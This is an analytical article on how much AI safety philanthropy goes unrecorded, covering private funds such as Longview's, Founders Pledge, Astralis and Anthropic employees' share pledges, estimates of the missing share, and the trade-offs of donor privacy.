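Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs several funds, mostly to reduce catastrophic risks. In late 2025, it said it had directed over $50 million that year and supported more than 50 projects. Its only fund open to everyone, the Emerging Challenges Fund, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, equal to about 3% of the money Longview directed. The fund made six grants, which it described in an annual report.

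Longview Philanthropy sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, so that those funds can support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". Its page *Frontier AI Fund* says that this private fund raised $20 million and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, an average of about $617,000 each. The page doesn't name the recipients. Potential donors of more than $100,000 can ask for the report.

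Searching other records for Longview's name helps little. Impala's *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc*, a page of US tax data, lists five grants. The largest, $219,000, was 48% of the money, so the five totaled only about $456,000. Gifts that donors make directly on Longview's advice would appear under the name of whichever entity legally paid them, if at all. Open Philanthropy lists $15,961,273 for Longview in October 2024, but that was general support paid to Longview, not money that Longview directed to others.

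Longview's totals also vary by date and definition. A staff member later put the 2025 figure at over $60 million, while a job advert from August 2026 gave over $75 million for all causes. Longview's hiring page gave a target of $200 million for 2026, which would make Longview the field's second-largest funder. Longview has since taken the page down, and a later advert said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger". The *Bulletin* still uses $200 million, which is reasonable as long as readers know it was a target.

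Even the small public part is shrinking. Longview is closing the Emerging Challenges Fund after a last round of grants in late 2026, and the Long-Term Future Fund has already closed. Giving What We Can had relied on these two funds to allocate donations for reducing catastrophic risks, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for evaluation.

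**Macroscopic Ventures** is a Swiss nonprofit, so a US tax return is unlikely to fill the gaps in what it publishes. *Macroscopic Ventures*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists around $30 million in total grants for 2025, including grants to causes other than AI safety, such as animal welfare. The page also names some past recipients, including the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Institute for Law and AI.

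Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, according to its grants page. *Macroscopic Ventures*, a page on the jobs site Impactpool, lists up to $100 million a year in "grants and investments". If both figures refer to the same budget, a list of gifts should include only the grants portion. The distinction between grants and investments matters for this funder in particular because it was an early investor in Anthropic.

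Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs, has a much more open public fund and a much larger private side. Its *2025 Impact Report* names all ten organisations that its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund supported that year, with amounts and purposes. The grants totalled $1.68 million. Seven of them, worth about $990,000, mainly funded work involving AI, such as talks between US and Chinese experts. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports over $1 million for frontier AI projects in those six months, so the fund's AI grants seem to have roughly doubled in pace.

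The fund took in $8.25 million in 2025, almost five times what it granted, so counting donations gives a much larger total for that year than counting grants.

Its grants were also tiny compared with what members gave elsewhere. Founders Pledge reports that members granted almost $298 million to charities in 2025, up 32%. Members can use its donor-advised funds in the US and the UK. Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* (2026) shows 102 grants worth $26.3 million from the US organisation's 2024 return. If the 32% applies to the $298 million, members gave about $226 million in 2024, and the return covers only about 12% of that. Most of the money probably went to causes other than AI, but no public source shows how much.

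A similar gap exists at Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia but gives no totals on its website. The *Bulletin* found the best public figures in an archived job advert, in which Astralis said it had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. That planned total is larger than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round.

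### Anthropic's employees

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could produce more unrecorded AI safety money than all of these funders together. About half of the company's staff take part in its share donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer employees pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would add about $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95. If both figures are right, roughly 65% of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate.

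This estimate covers promised shares, so its value changes with the share price. The price fell to $87.64 within three trading days, which would cut the combined $76 billion to about $70 billion. Nobody has published how much of it employees intend to give to AI safety. But if they gave 1% of the $76 billion to the field, that $760 million would be more than the *Bulletin*'s 2025 total for all funders combined.

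Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The company works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If an employee puts shares into a donor-advised fund in May 2027, the provider's return for that calendar year could be due as late as November 2028, and would include the gift only in a total. The grant from the fund to a charity might come years later.

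Anthropic's own accounts may be a better guide to the total. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that figures the company gave prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for this giving. Such accounts can show what the match costs shareholders, but not which employees gave or which charities will benefit.

The seven cofounders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so they should be counted as plans rather than gifts. Some caution is warranted because the Navigation Fund, a foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, and the *Bulletin* found no sign that the money had materialised.

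Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times, according to AsiaOne. The donors are known in this case, but they have not disclosed which nonprofit received the stake, and the amount is not public either. If the nonprofit has to file a US return, someone may eventually find the shares listed there.

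### Estimates of the missing share

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of all unrecorded AI safety giving. The best figures cover single funders that publish both a total and a list of grants, since the difference between them shows how much the list omits. The Long-Term Future Fund is the clearest example. The *Bulletin* compared the fund's public database with a payout chart in EA Funds' website data and found 123 grants, worth $4.9 million, that appeared only in the chart. For 2025 the two sources agreed exactly.

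| What the estimate covers | Missing from the list | Method | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, lifetime | 14% of $35.5 million | Payout chart minus database | A count |
| BlueDot's rapid grants, to November 2026 | 40% of $3.5 million | Published total minus browsable list | A count |
| AISTOF in 2025 | 88% of $15 million | Estimated total minus payments on Manifund | Mostly a guess |
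| Funders without full lists, 2025 | 19% of $566 million | Their share of the *Bulletin*'s total | Partly guesses |
| Funders without full lists, 2026 | 38% of $1.85 billion | Their share of the *Bulletin*'s forecasts | Mostly guesses |

The AISTOF row shows how uncertain the guesses are. By November the *Bulletin* had replaced its earlier figure of $10 million for 2025 with $15 million, a guess from Manifund's Trace database. The increase doesn't mean that anyone found another $5 million in grants. AISTOF itself has published only totals, including a count of more than 150 grants since September 2023.

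The last two rows are totals of the *Bulletin*'s figures for funders that don't publish full lists. For 2025 these funders are Longview, Macroscopic and AISTOF, and the total is $105 million. For 2026 they also include Astralis, the German GTR AI Safety Fund and the OpenAI Foundation, and the total is $700 million. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of that. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list by November. If it publishes one, the 2026 share would fall to about 24%.

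Both percentages are rough. They count every grant from these funders as missing, although recipients and other databases reveal some of them. Trace, for instance, collects disclosures from recipients as well as funders. But the percentages also omit direct gifts, most giving by AI company staff, and the grants that Coefficient Giving and other listed funders never publish. For 2025, at least several percent of the money had no public entry, and a fifth is quite plausible. A more precise estimate would need data that nobody has released.

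Older totals have the same problem, often without a warning. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. That estimate used Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it would have missed private gifts that never appeared there.

### How the gaps distort conclusions

Public records almost certainly undercount donors. The 2,171 people who gave to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025 gave an average of about $690, and a recipient's list of supporters might show them all as one fund. If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are donating shares, they alone make up about 2,650 donors, more than three times the number of funders in Trace.

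Counting payers can overstate the number of independent large donors, even while it misses thousands of small ones, because a few wealthy donors can each appear under several names. Moskovitz's money, for example, reaches the field through Good Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and some of it may pass through donor-advised funds.

The largest funder's recorded share is probably too high. In the *Bulletin*'s 2025 column, Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of $566 million, or 72%. If another $100 million is missing, the true share could be anywhere from 61%, if none of that money came through Coefficient Giving, to 76%, if all of it did. The recorded share is too high if Coefficient Giving directed less than 72% of the missing money. That seems likely because most of the channels described above belong to other donors, but it isn't certain, since Coefficient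 Giving leaves some of its own grants unpublished and also recommends grants that its clients pay for.

Unrecorded gifts could make growth in giving look either slower or faster than it is. If total giving doubles from $500 million to $1 billion while the unrecorded share rises from 20% to 40%, the records will show growth of only 50%, from $400 million to $600 million. Giving by Anthropic's staff could cause an error like this from 2027 onwards.

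Adding a new funder to a list can make growth look too fast. The *Bulletin*'s table leaves Astralis blank for 2025 and lists $100 million for 2026. Astralis says in a job advert that it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so some of that was probably in 2025. Treating the blank as zero would count all $100 million as new. A fairer comparison would use only funders with figures for both years, though it would miss growth from real newcomers.

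The gaps also affect which kinds of work seem well funded. Longview keeps its confidential and higher-variance projects in private funds. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, grantees of its public fund often benefit from having thousands of small donors, which helps them show independence from major funders and the AI industry. The six public grants are therefore not a representative sample of what Longview supports. Policy work appears in both the public and the private funds, so it isn't clear whether the public list overrepresents or underrepresents it.

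### Should these gifts be public?

The case for keeping donors' names private is strong when the donors work at AI companies. If an engineer gave to a group that campaigns to slow down AI development and her employer could look up the gift, it might hurt her career, and reporters might read it as a sign of dissent inside the company. Many charities would also contact her. *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises concerns about every organisation pitching Anthropic's staff directly and about fundraisers being dishonest with them. A public list of donors would make both problems worse.

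Large funders risk political exposure too. Smith (2026) writes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving's ties to effective altruism have helped make it a target for industry critics who think fears about AI are overstated. Recipients may also want privacy, for example for their physical safety or because publicising their research would be dangerous.

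These reasons justify withholding different facts, though. An engineer who fears for her job needs her name kept out of the record, but she may not mind the public learning that an anonymous donor gave $50,000 to a particular group. Someone working on a dangerous subject may need the recipient's name withheld but not mind the donor being named. Most of these people don't need the whole gift kept secret.

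Secrecy also harms the field. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post about a public funding database, points out that outsiders can't tell whether a project is already fully funded or "desperately needs $30K to survive another quarter". Donors who can't see each other's gifts may all support the same popular project while a better one closes. To avoid this, they need to know each gift's recipient, amount and date, but hardly need the donor's name.

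A donor's name matters most when the donor could profit from the work they fund. If a think tank recommends rules that would hurt Anthropic's competitors, readers would reasonably want to know whether its funding came from people who own Anthropic shares. Moskovitz and Tuna gave their stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, but as long as that nonprofit is undisclosed, outsiders can't check who benefits when the share price rises.

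**Aggregate reporting**, which the Transformative AI Fund has promised for its private grants, is the most promising compromise for grants that funders can't list. Totals by cause are especially useful, but small categories need combining, because the total for a category with only one private grant would reveal that grant's amount. Funders could also publish how many donors they have and what share of their money the largest one gave. Astralis says it has "well over a dozen donors across several countries" and that no single donor dominates, but a percentage would be easier to interpret.

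Delayed reporting works best when the risk is temporary. The Future of Life Institute published its 2025 grants in July 2026, and a delay like that can protect a project until its launch or let a negotiation finish. It helps the engineer much less, because her employer could still find her name a year later. For people in her position, an entry that permanently omits the name is safer.

Gifts to AI policy groups are the hardest to settle this way, because the donors with the most to fear from publicity may be those whose interests readers most need to know about. A group could publish the share of its income that comes from AI companies and their employees without naming anyone. Astralis refuses such money, along with money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. The rule is clear, but a grantee that can't see the donor list has to trust Astralis to enforce it.
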